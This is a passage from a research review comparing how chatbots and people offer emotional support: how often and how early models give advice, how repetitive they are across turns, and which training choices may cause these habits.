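For Study 1, Gueorguieva and colleagues hired 27 freelance writers with degrees in psychology or a related field and asked them to give the best empathic response they could, replying as a close friend would and at any length. The writers paraphrased in 91.0% of their replies and gave advice in 88.6%, almost the same rate as Llama 3.1. They also favoured the ten tactics in nearly the same order as the models, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models are not unusually prone to giving advice compared with these writers. The larger differences are that the models' replies vary less and never mention personal experiences, which appeared in 17.2% of the writers' replies.

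The comparison with freelancers may make the models look more like human writers than they are. Some freelancers may have learned a similar sequence in their training, and Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that a few may have used a chatbot to write their replies. If so, replies from people without that training or a chatbot's help would match the template even less than the freelancers' 40.3%.

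The people in Study 2 were ordinary Reddit users. For each post, the researchers took the comment with the most votes among those of at least 100 words. These commenters paraphrased, validated and advised less than the freelancers, and 68.2% of their comments contained self-disclosure. They also used more words per tactic than GPT-4o. Their comments averaged 183 words and 7.2 tactics, or about 25 words per tactic, while GPT-4o used 11.3 tactics in 179 words, or about 16 words per tactic.

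Self-disclosure makes it hard to count the advice and information in these comments. If a commenter writes "I stayed two more years after they passed me over, and I regret it," a coder would correctly label it a story, but the reader may well take it as advice to leave.

In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) read 50 posts with their replies and noticed that community members often gave advice implicitly, by describing their own experiences. The models gave explicit, structured guidance, often in bullet points, and repeatedly suggested a therapist or a support group. Community members also asked follow-up questions before answering.

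Their main comparison is far larger, covering 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, the 138,758 replies members wrote, and replies from three models prompted with the same posts. Two classifiers from earlier research marked each reply as high or low in emotional support and in informational support. The averages run from 0 to 1 and are best read as the share of replies a classifier marked high.

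| Writer | Emotional support | Informational support | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community members | 0.49 | 0.52 | 77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 471 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 332 |

All three models scored higher than the community members on both kinds of support, but their balance differed. GPT-4 Turbo outscored the members by 30 points on emotional support and 10 on informational support, contrary to the usual complaint that chatbots favour information. Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B leaned towards information by 12 and 10 points. They also wrote two to three times as much as GPT-4 Turbo, which left more room for explanations and suggestions.

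These numbers are rougher than the size of the dataset suggests. In earlier tests, the classifiers were right 71% of the time for emotional support and 77% for informational support. Many community replies were also brief remarks or follow-up questions that weren't attempts at support, which lowers the human averages. Something may also have gone wrong in scoring the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B. They received about 0.03 out of 1 on separate measures of empathy, politeness and formality, while GPT-4 Turbo and the community members both scored at least 0.67. Such low politeness scores are implausible for these models, so their support scores may be unreliable too.

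*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares how physicians, fellow caregivers and two chatbots answered 85 questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. Physicians answered concisely and went straight to advice. ChatGPT's answers were about as informative as the physicians' and contained more markers of emotional support than the caregivers'. But ChatGPT mostly gave advice, while the caregivers also wrote about working through emotions, legal and financial worries, and daily care. The second chatbot, which could draw on caregivers' forum discussions, gave answers barely distinguishable from ChatGPT's.

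Volunteers on a crisis text line are at the other extreme. According to *Empath* (2026), reassurance and questions made up more than half of the support strategies that an automated classifier found in their messages, while suggestions and information were less frequent. Volunteers can ask a question and wait for the answer, but a model limited to one reply cannot. Even so, a reply that looks normal beside a physician's could look very directive beside a volunteer's.

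### How much advice follows the validation

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies to people who had supposedly received a harassing social media comment, and counted the suggestions in each reply. They chose six comments, from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die". The replies came from 604 members of the public, 216 mental health professionals and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B.

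GPT-4o extracted the distinct coping strategies from each reply. The models' replies contained 5.6 strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in the replies written by people. Ways of avoiding the harasser, such as ignoring or blocking them, made up 75% of the strategies from members of the public, 56% of those from professionals, and 35% of those from the models. The models' replies more often suggested confronting or reporting the harasser, or seeking support from other people.

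In Bergner and colleagues' examples for the severe comments, a member of the public calls the message awful, says to ignore it, offers to talk and adds "You are loved." GPT-4o also begins with sympathy, then drafts a courteous reply to send the harasser, recommends reporting and blocking them, and suggests turning to friends, family or a professional.

More advice did not come with less validation. GPT-4o also rated every reply from 1 to 7 for emotional validation and for "action orientation", meaning how much the reply encouraged and helped the person to act.

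| Writer | Emotional validation | Action orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 2.60 | 3.37 |
| Mental health professionals | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| Models | 5.92 | 6.82 |

The models scored far above both the public and the professionals on both measures, and the results held after Bergner and colleagues adjusted for length. The models tended to offer a full plan of action even for mild insults that probably didn't call for one, such as being told to "get lost" by a stranger online. Their action scores for mild insults were close to the maximum, at 6.68, compared with 2.99 for the public and 2.43 for the professionals.

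The task in this experiment was to advise someone on how to respond, so the results show how much advice models give when it is requested, not whether they give it when nobody wants it. Another weakness is that GPT-4o rated its own replies along with everyone else's.

Bergner and colleagues partly made up for that with a second experiment, in which they asked 431 people to imagine receiving one of the comments and then rate a reply from GPT-4o, one from a professional and one from a member of the public. Participants rated GPT-4o's replies almost equally on validation (5.25 out of 7) and action orientation (5.22), so their ratings did not show the tilt towards action found in the automated scores. They also felt more heard by GPT-4o (5.43) than by the members of the public (4.39) or the professionals (4.15). A reply full of strategies can evidently still feel attentive, at least to someone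 who is unsure what to do and is only imagining the insult.

All six models in the Reddit studies validated feelings in about nine in ten replies or more. When replies in these studies lean towards information, they do so after that acknowledgement, through the number of suggestions and how much of the reply they take up. But close to half of the replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in Study 2 contained no advice.

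Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there is less evidence on newer ones. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 offered practical help more readily than the companion apps Replika and Character.AI when users described inner distress, but they studied whole conversations rather than single replies. Chi and colleagues coded single replies from a much newer model, GPT-5.6, and found validation and other soothing behaviour in at least 80% of them. This suggests that replies still open with validation, but none of the study's nine labels records advice, so it doesn't show how often a list of suggestions still follows.

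## How advice and comfort are distributed over a conversation

A helper can spread comfort and advice over several messages. They can listen first and advise later, or discover that the person doesn't want advice at all. A suggestion that might annoy someone in the first reply can help them by the fifth.

Suppose a chatbot answers the promotion message with "Ask your manager what the decision was based on." The person may already have asked and heard that they lack "presence". The advice is then useless, and the person has to explain why. If the chatbot had first learned what the manager said, it could have suggested asking the manager for an example of presence.

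*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) includes a similar worked case, in which someone who has failed before is afraid of freezing under pressure in a technical round. One model offers practice options in its second reply, before it is clear why the round feels so threatening. The researchers' model validates the effect of the earlier failures and waits until the obstacle is specific before proposing two low-pressure steps. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their method, so it shows what good timing might look like, but not that people benefit from it.

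### Models in the role of therapist

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the timing of advice and comfort. Its framework, BOLT, uses 259 transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients work out their own reasons for changing a habit. Earlier researchers had rated 155 of the sessions high quality and 104 low quality.

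BOLT simulates therapy in two ways. In one, a model reads a real transcript up to one of the client's turns and writes the therapist's next reply. In the other, GPT-4 plays a client based on a real one and talks to the model being tested for up to 20 turns. Chiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, and told each to act as a professional therapist.

They used a prompted GPT model to sort the therapists' replies into 13 behaviours. Six are reflections, which restate a client's needs, emotions, values, conflicts or strengths, or the consequences of what they do. Three are open questions, about experiences, perspectives or emotions. The others are problem-solving, planning, normalising (validation and reassurance) and psychoeducation, which means explaining symptoms, treatments or ways of coping. The model's average F1 score across the 13 behaviours was 57.7%, compared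 with 14.1% for random guessing. It made many mistakes, so small differences in the results deserve little weight.

GPT-4 used problem-solving in 47.6% of its replies, 31.9 percentage points more than the average human therapist. The human average was therefore about 16%, so GPT-4 offered solutions roughly three times as often. GPT-3.5 exceeded the human average by 23.1 points, and the larger and smaller Llama models by 19.9 and 8.5 points.

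When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 still exceeded the human average for problem-solving by 18.1 points. This gap was smaller than its overall gap, so its extra problem-solving was not concentrated in the emotional moments. In those moments, high-quality human therapists used reflections on emotions more than low-quality therapists did, by 15.9 points.

However, all four models reflected on clients' emotions more than the average therapist did, by 3.4 to 7.9 points, and they reflected on needs and strengths more than even the high-quality therapists. GPT-4 also normalised more, by 24.9 points. Chiu and colleagues count that against it, because normalising was more common in the low-quality sessions. Their conclusion that models often resemble low-quality therapists is therefore based partly on excess reassurance, not only on excess advice.

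To measure timing, they recorded the turn in which each behaviour first appeared and compared it with average human therapy. A dash means they reported no difference.

| First appearance | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-70B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 0.5 turns earlier | – | 0.9 turns earlier | – |
| Planning | 2.6 turns earlier | 1.8 turns earlier | 3.2 turns earlier | – |
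| Normalising | 1.0 turn later | – | 2.1 turns later | 2.3 turns later |

Most of the models therefore started planning earlier than human therapists and reassuring later. Chiu and colleagues cite psychotherapy research suggesting that solving problems before empathising can harm the relationship between therapist and client.

The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on frequency. A behaviour that a model uses more often tends to appear earlier by chance, which may explain some of the early problem-solving, but not why GPT-4 normalised so often and yet started late. The shifts in timing are also small compared with those between human therapists. In high-quality sessions, therapists first reflected on emotions 5.3 turns earlier than in low-quality ones, and on needs 8.8 turns earlier. The paper's summary table is also more favourable to the models than its text. The table lists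 the timing of six of GPT-4's 13 behaviours as closer to high-quality therapy and only one as closer to low-quality therapy, while the text describes four as resembling low-quality therapy.

Motivational interviewing relies on clients finding their own reasons to change, so it is a demanding comparison for a model that tends to give advice. Chiu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 212 transcripts that included other kinds of therapy and found similar results. They did not measure whether clients got better.

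Human supporters also sometimes give advice too early. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts reviewed conversations between human peer supporters and a simulated client. The experts found that the supporters commonly gave advice before understanding the client's concerns, in both short and long sessions.

### Sympathy that repeats itself

Comfort can also be badly distributed over a conversation. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ClientCAST, a method meant to assess model therapists from the client's side. A language model plays a client whose problems, symptoms and personality traits are taken from a real counselling transcript. After the session, the simulated client fills in questionnaires that clinical psychologists use, covering the session's outcome, the relationship with the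 therapist and the client's feelings.

Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8×7B as therapists for simulated clients. The clients rated their relationship with these models about as highly as with human therapists. They rated the sessions as feeling less positive and smooth than high-quality human sessions, but more so than low-quality ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models used emotion words 1.27 to 2.16 times as often as human therapists and relied too heavily on openings such as "It is understandable..." and "That is really tough..." Human therapists, especially in the better sessions, helped clients explore their feelings and used words such as "what" and "if" more often. The models wrote 49 to 83 words per reply, compared with 25 to 28 for the human therapists.

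The word counts are more reliable than the questionnaires, because a language model filled in the questionnaires about another model's work and may have given higher ratings to phrases it would have written itself. The simulated clients' ratings of outcome and relationship distinguished high-quality human sessions from low-quality ones, but their ratings of positive feeling did not. The researchers judge the stock phrases to be excessive but don't report how often each one appeared.

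*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) covers 27,778 AI-drafted messages that crisis counsellors edited. The counsellors removed empathy statements from 33.5% of these messages and added empathy phrases to only 7.5%. They removed questions from 55.0%. Some cut or softened early questions so that the client could lead the conversation, while others valued the system's questions. These percentages cover only edited messages, so they don't show how many drafts the counsellors sent unchanged.

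### When a problem comes out piece by piece

People rarely tell a chatbot everything in one message. To imitate this, Star and colleagues used 472 Reddit posts from five communities, including forums for mothers, fathers and non-binary people. A language model split each post into passages, copied word for word and averaging 23 words. Each passage had to contain something to respond to, such as a complaint, an emotion or a question. The researchers sent the passages one at a time, typically about five per post, and the chatbot answered each one with access to the earlier exchange.

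Validation was nearly as common as advice in Llama-3.1-8B's turns (55.7% and 58.9%), partly because the instructions told the model to be compassionate, listen actively and "validate their feelings". They didn't ask for advice, and how often the model gave it varied with the subject. Advice appeared in 66.4% of turns in the fathers' forum, where people often described concrete problems with childcare or custody, and in 49.8% in r/TwoXChromosomes, a women's forum.

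Star and colleagues studied whether Llama changed its support as a user seemed more upset. Asking the model about the user's distress would have altered the conversation, so they estimated the model's representation of that distress from its internal activity. Another language model first read conversations up to a certain point and labeled the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate or worse. The researchers then ran the same text through Llama, recorded the values inside the network at the last piece of text, and fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from those values. The final estimate combined probes from three layers of the network, which had an average F1 score of about 0.76 on held-out conversations.

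As estimated distress rose from none to moderate or worse, teaching fell from 35.8% of Llama's turns to 8.3%, and validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. Empathy and referrals to outside help also rose. Llama explained less to people it seemed to classify as distressed, but gave them about as much advice.

The second model, OLMo-3-7B, also taught less as estimated distress rose. Its advice fell by 11.8 points, while its validation stayed between 60% and 67%. The drop in teaching is the best-supported result because it appeared in both models and human coders agreed with the automated labels more on teaching than on validation.

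The distress estimate has serious limits. For posts that human readers had judged to show no distress, the probe labeled only 17.6% of turns "none" and 55.4% "mild". Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the readers rated whole posts while the probe rated each turn. But because the probe so rarely assigns "none", that group contains few turns, and the 35.8% figure for teaching is unreliable. A probe can also detect information in a network that the network doesn't use to generate text, so the results don't show that the estimated distress caused the change in support.

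The coding may exaggerate the change as well. Each turn could have at most three labels, so labeling validation and empathy left less room to record teaching. Highly emotional passages may also contain less to explain.

Comfort can displace information, as it does in one conversation where a 16-year-old writes that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he wants advice. The model first tells him not to call himself stupid, then raises school, work and parenting. When he says he wants to be a good husband and father, it praises him as "very sweet and selfless". He then says he doesn't know what to do, what to buy or where to find parenting courses. The model replies with a numbered list that starts with staying calm and ends with the assurance that he will be "an amazing dad".

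Given the whole post at once, the same model suggested talking to his partner, finding a trusted adult, taking a parenting course and planning his finances. Star and colleagues conclude that praise can gradually replace help that a person has asked for. Their example supports this only in part, since the last reply still contained advice, but it does show a person receiving less informational support than he wanted.

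Real users would have taken the conversation in other directions. In these simulations, the next passage came regardless of the model's reply, so nobody could object to a suggestion or say they had already tried it.

### Advice too early and too late

Most of the models above are small or date from 2024 or earlier. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) examines timing in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The researchers gave the model a memory of past chats, built simulated users from the real chatbot histories of 22 people, and ran each simulated user through 60 sessions. In most simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

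After consulting mental health professionals, the researchers divided recovery into four states: in acute crisis, settling, open to next steps and rebuilding a routine. They also divided the assistant's advice into immediate help, links to ongoing support and long-term care. Advice is premature if it suits a later state than the user's, unless the user asked for it or, in an acute crisis, safety required a link to further support. Advice lags if the user has already shown readiness for a later kind. During a panic attack, for example, a breathing exercise is well timed, but a long-term plan for managing anxiety is premature.

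Of the assistant's advice, 20.8% was premature when users never brought up the crisis again and 14.9% when they did. Min and colleagues also compared turns after a crisis with calm stretches of the same conversations. After a crisis, the assistant gave advice in fewer turns (68.3%, compared with 74.4%), but more of that advice was premature (7.4%, compared with 2.3%).

Advice also often lagged behind what users were ready for. In the anxiety simulations where the user didn't return to the crisis, 41.6% of the advice given to users who were ready for next steps lagged. The share was 25.9% after suicidal thoughts and 19.0% after self-harm. An assistant that always waited longer before suggesting next steps would make this error more often.

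The assistant adjusted somewhat to users' tone. When users sounded upset, it asked more questions and offered more affirmations, but it still gave advice in 65.4% of turns, compared with 69.4% to 72.8% for other tones. It also misjudged users who were stuck. When users returned to the crisis, became distressed and then disengaged, 18.4% of its advice was premature, compared with 10.1% when they were clearly recovering.

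These results come from one assistant and from users simulated by a smaller model. They concern whether a kind of advice suits a stage of recovery, not whether the person felt heard before receiving it. Whether the assistant acknowledges the person's feelings does not determine whether its advice counts as premature or well timed.

### How often a tactic comes back

A chatbot can time its first piece of advice well but then keep giving advice in every reply. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Llama-2-70B, and compared them with 50 conversations between people. Automated taggers marked each sentence for the ten tactics that Gueorguieva and colleagues had developed for single replies.

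Depending on the model, 64% to 89% of the chatbots' turns contained advice and 63% to 80% contained information. The human supporters used the ten tactics more evenly.

Zhan and colleagues define the stickiness of a tactic as the probability that it appears in one turn, given that it appeared in the supporter's previous turn:

stickiness of T = P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1)

Suppose a chatbot and a friend each send four replies to the person who lost the promotion.

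| Turn (invented example) | Chatbot | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validation, advice | Validation |
| 2 | Validation, advice, information | Questioning |
| 3 | Validation, advice | Paraphrasing, questioning |
| 4 | Advice, information | Advice |

The chatbot's first three turns contain seven tactics that could recur in the next turn, and five of them do, so its stickiness is 5/7, or 0.71. The friend's first three turns contain four such tactics, and only the question in turn 2 recurs, so the friend's stickiness is 1/4, or 0.25. Both give advice by the end, but the chatbot gives it throughout the conversation.

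In the real conversations, stickiness was 0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Llama-2-70B, compared with 0.27 for people. Ordinary measures of similarity mostly miss this difference, because a chatbot can give different advice in each turn and still be giving advice every time. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, consecutive turns were about equally similar for models (0.86) and people (0.87).

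Part of the difference arises because models use more tactics per turn, so more of them recur by chance. The human supporters averaged 1.97 of the ten tactics per turn. If all ten were equally common and each turn were independent of the last, about 20% of tactics would recur by chance. Two small Qwen3 models that Zhan and colleagues tested averaged about 4.5 and 4.7 tactics per reply, which raises the chance level to 45% to 47%. Their measured stickiness was 0.51 and 0.57, so they exceeded chance by about as much as people did.

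Numbers alone probably don't explain the repetition, though. Zhan and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to use a tactic if it had appeared in their previous turn, while for people this made little difference.

It is uncertain whether users mind stickiness. In 69 conversations rated by users, people were somewhat less willing to use the chatbot again when its stickiness was higher (a correlation of −0.29), but this could easily be a chance result because eight correlations were tested. Stickiness had no reliable link with how successful, engaging or positive they found the conversation.

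The real conversations also come from models several generations old. *HEART* (2026) includes newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its researchers took 300 unfinished support conversations, had three people and 16 models each write the next reply, and compared how often the two groups used each of 15 strategies. The models relied mostly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider range. In 20 conversations where the help-seeker was angry, sceptical or refused help, the models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving, while people more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary. This suggests that the habit persists in newer models, but the results group old and new models together by developer, and 20 conversations is a small sample.

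### Training a model to vary its tactics

Zhan and colleagues tried to reduce the repetition by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reinforcement learning method called MINT. For each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. MINT scores them and trains the model to produce replies more like those that scored above the group's average.

The most successful version adds two scores. The first is for quality and comes from a reward model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies. The second is for novelty, meaning how far the mix of tactics in the new reply differs from the mix in the supporter's previous turn. If q_k is the share of tactic k in the new reply and p_k its share in the previous turn, the novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

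D = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

The researchers add 0.1 to the count of every tactic because the formula doesn't work when a share is zero. They also cap D at 5.

Suppose the previous turn had one sentence of validation and one of advice. After 0.1 is added to each tactic's count, these two tactics have shares of 1.1/3, or 0.367, and the other eight have shares of 0.1/3, or 0.033. A new reply that also has one sentence of validation and one of advice scores D = 0. A reply with one sentence of validation and one question scores 0.80. A reply with one paraphrase and one question has no tactics in common with the previous turn and scores 1.60.

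MINT rescales the quality and novelty scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of eight, so that neither dominates. A novel reply therefore gains little if its quality is poor. MINT also reduces the total score for replies longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To test the result, Zhan and colleagues had the models write the supporter's turns in the 50 conversations between people. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as validation, encouragement to say more and unsolicited advice. Its scores agreed with the experts' median ratings about as well as the best-matched pair of experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.58). The scoring guidelines favour validating the person before offering solutions. In one example from the guidelines, a person says they are too drained for yoga, and the supporter wrongly tells them to push themselves.

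| Writer | Words per reply | Overall empathy | Unsolicited advice | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 21 | 2.90 | 1.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 75 | 3.75 | 2.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, quality score only | 205 | 4.62 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, MINT | 170 | 4.67 | 1.11 | 0.42 |

MINT reduced the 4B model's stickiness by 26% and its unsolicited advice by 45%. It also increased empathy, but training on the quality score alone increased it nearly as much. The novelty score mainly reduced advice and repetition. On the 1.7B model, MINT reduced unsolicited advice by 40% but left stickiness unchanged at 0.51. Training on quality alone had raised stickiness to 0.65, and adding the novelty score brought it back down.

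By the judge's assessment, the 4B model gave barely more unsolicited advice before training than the human supporters did. The humans repeated themselves less, but they also validated less and scored lower on empathy, so more varied support was not necessarily better.

The way researchers define variety affects whether a model repeats its tactics from turn to turn. Another version of MINT rewarded replies for using many tactics at once, and the 4B model learned to use an average of 8.8 of the ten in each reply. Stickiness rose to 0.86, close to the 0.88 expected by chance, because a model that uses nearly every tactic in one turn has few new ones left for the next.

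MINT has not yet been tested in live conversations. In the tests, each new reply followed turns written by people, so the model's own earlier replies never affected the conversation. The novelty score also doesn't account for what the person needs. Moving from validation to advice scores the same as moving from advice to validation, and someone who is still upset may need the same comfort twice.

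## How training may produce the tendency

Chiu and colleagues suggested preference training as a cause of GPT-4's frequent problem-solving but did not test this. Other researchers have pointed to the text that models learn to imitate, the examples used in instruction tuning, the practice of judging replies one at a time, and models' limited ability to identify which kind of support fits. More than one of these may contribute. A good explanation must also account for validation, because models that are too quick to give advice are just as quick to validate feelings.

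### Imitating people who give advice

The advice may come from the human text used in pretraining. The freelance writers in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues gave advice nearly as often as the models did, so a model that imitated such writers would often give advice even before later training.

Models continue to imitate their training examples after pretraining. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a supporter model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. The model improved particularly on suggestions, experience and informativeness. The paper attributes these gains to the reference replies, which emphasised shared experiences and practical solutions.

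This shows that advice in the training data carries over to the model, but not that web text explains the habits of general-purpose chatbots. Human text also contains questions, personal stories and one-line sympathy, which chatbots use less than people do, so something besides the text must affect which kinds of reply they imitate.

### Treating every message as a task

Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate for that filter. If its examples always answer a request in full, a model may learn to treat every message as a request for a finished piece of work. It would then treat the promotion message as a request for career help.

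Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* and offer some evidence from UltraChat, a synthetic set of instruction-tuning conversations. They found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.83% of samples. This data therefore gives a model many examples of answering and few of trying to find out more. They did not count how many samples involved distress, or how often those samples contained advice.

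### Preferring the complete answer

Preference optimisation could strengthen the tendency to answer distress with advice and information. For most requests, a full, clear answer is better than a question or a brief remark, and raters may judge replies to someone's bad news by the same standard. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that raters who differ in many ways can still agree on accuracy, relevance and clarity. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of comparisons, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. The difference is small, and the dataset covers requests of every kind, not just those involving distress.

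Training can also exaggerate a preference for longer answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a reward model on comparisons of empathetic replies in which the better reply was usually longer. When they used it to train a chatbot, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps, regardless of quality. They did not count suggestions, but replies that long have room for many.

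Preference optimisation can also make advice more useful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether advice serves the person's goal. On messages that combined a practical constraint with distress, OLMo-2 7B failed 52.3% of the time both before and after instruction tuning, but 13.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). A model could improve on this benchmark without giving advice more often.

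### Judging one reply at a time

A question may be worth asking only because it improves a later reply. If raters judge each reply separately, they don't credit the question for that improvement. Suppose a chatbot can respond to the promotion message in two ways, and someone scores each reply out of ten.

| Approach (invented scores) | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once, then add more advice | 6 | 6 |
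| Ask what the manager said, then advise | 4 | 9 |

Training on first replies favours advising at once, by 6 to 4. Training on how the conversation ends favours asking, by 9 to 6.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a credit-assignment problem in *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots that serve users' long-term well-being. The outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers train on signals they can collect immediately. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the published data for OLMo 3's preference stage has 260,000 pairs, of which 10,000 are specifically multi-turn. Even a multi-turn pair may compare only two versions of the next reply, without following the conversation to its end.

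This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on scores for single replies and one on scores for whole conversations, and compare how soon each gives advice.

### Counting questions and acknowledgements

Shaikh and colleagues ran the most direct test of how training affects supportive conversation. They studied grounding, the work people do to make sure they understand each other. They counted three signs of it: follow-up questions to learn more about what the person said, clarifying questions to check what the person meant, and acknowledgements, such as "I see", that only show understanding.

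The researchers took 100 ESConv conversations and cut each to 22 messages. For each of the human supporter's messages, they gave a model the conversation so far and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages, with an average F1 score of 0.89 on held-out conversations.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
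|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 7B, pretrained | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
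| Llama 7B, then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, while ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked them less than half as often. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to explain the difference, so the researchers studied open models.

The researchers instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, saving ten copies of the model during each stage. For each copy they calculated Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model asked or acknowledged at the same points as the human supporter. More instruction tuning made no clear difference. Agreement on all three acts tended to fall with more DPO, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. But the researchers had started DPO from the instruction-tuned copy with the highest agreement. A copy picked for its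 high score will often score lower when measured again, just by chance, which may account for part of the fall.

The counts are more mixed. DPO reduced Mistral's follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0%, but raised its acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human rate. Its agreement with human supporters on when to acknowledge fell from 0.27 to 0.19, so many of the added acknowledgements came where the human supporter had done something else. The Llama models, which other researchers had trained on human feedback, asked fewer follow-up questions under both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. Their acknowledgements fell slightly, and clarifying questions rose slightly under PPO.

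The Llama results also suggest that preference optimisation accounts for only part of the shortage of follow-up questions. The pretrained model already asked them 12.3 points less often than people did, and the gap grew to 16.7 points after instruction tuning and DPO. About three quarters of the final gap therefore existed before instruction tuning.

This evidence about advice is indirect, because Shaikh and colleagues did not count advice. Whether a reply asks a question doesn't show how much advice it gives, since a reply with a question may also contain five suggestions. Their definition of acknowledgement is also narrow. The combined reply to the promotion message apologises and validates, but it would not qualify because it goes on to advise. ChatGPT-3.5's rate of 1.1% therefore doesn't mean that it rarely recognised feelings. In one published example, it tells a person who has upset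 their friends, "I can understand why that would make you feel down", but this doesn't count as a grounding act.

The researchers came closer to measuring advice when they read 160 turns in which the person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't. In 58 of the 132 turns they could classify, the person acknowledged what the help-seeker had said. The researchers defined this category by contrast with going straight to suggestions and solutions. This confirms that the pattern occurs, but it can't show how common it is, because the researchers chose only turns where the model's reply lacked a grounding act.

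Instructing ChatGPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, without overdoing either, raised its follow-up questions to 42.3%, one and a half times the human rate, but its acknowledgements reached only 2.5%. The model could evidently ask questions but was poor at judging when to ask them. Its agreement with the human supporters on follow-up questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Two counsellors who independently wrote the next message in 50 conversations had an agreement of 0.36.

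### Not knowing which strategy fits

In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that models fall back on a few familiar support strategies when uncertain, because pretraining leaves them with weak knowledge of which strategy suits a situation.

To measure a model's knowledge, the researchers had it answer each dialogue ten times, with a different example in the prompt each time. They call a dialogue "highly known" if all ten answers used the human supporter's strategy, "weakly known" if only some did, and "unknown" if none did.

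They used these groups to train the models by reinforcement learning. If e is the entropy of the model's ten choices and there are eight strategies, the main part of the reward is:

- for highly and weakly known dialogues, c + (1 − e / log 8)
- for unknown dialogues, c + e / log 8

If six of the ten answers choose the right strategy and four choose reassurance, the reward is 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28, and it would rise if the model settled on the right strategy. If all ten wrongly choose reassurance, the reward is 0. If they split evenly between reassurance and questions, both wrong, the reward is 0.33, so the model is encouraged to try alternatives when it is always wrong. A further term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

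The table gives proficiency and preference bias on ESConv, using the measures that Kang and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B proficiency | Qwen2.5-7B bias | Llama-3.1-8B proficiency | Llama-3.1-8B bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.13 | 2.22 | 7.59 | 2.34 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 12.41 | 1.19 | 12.61 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning on ESConv | 22.10 | 1.79 | 21.79 | 1.30 |
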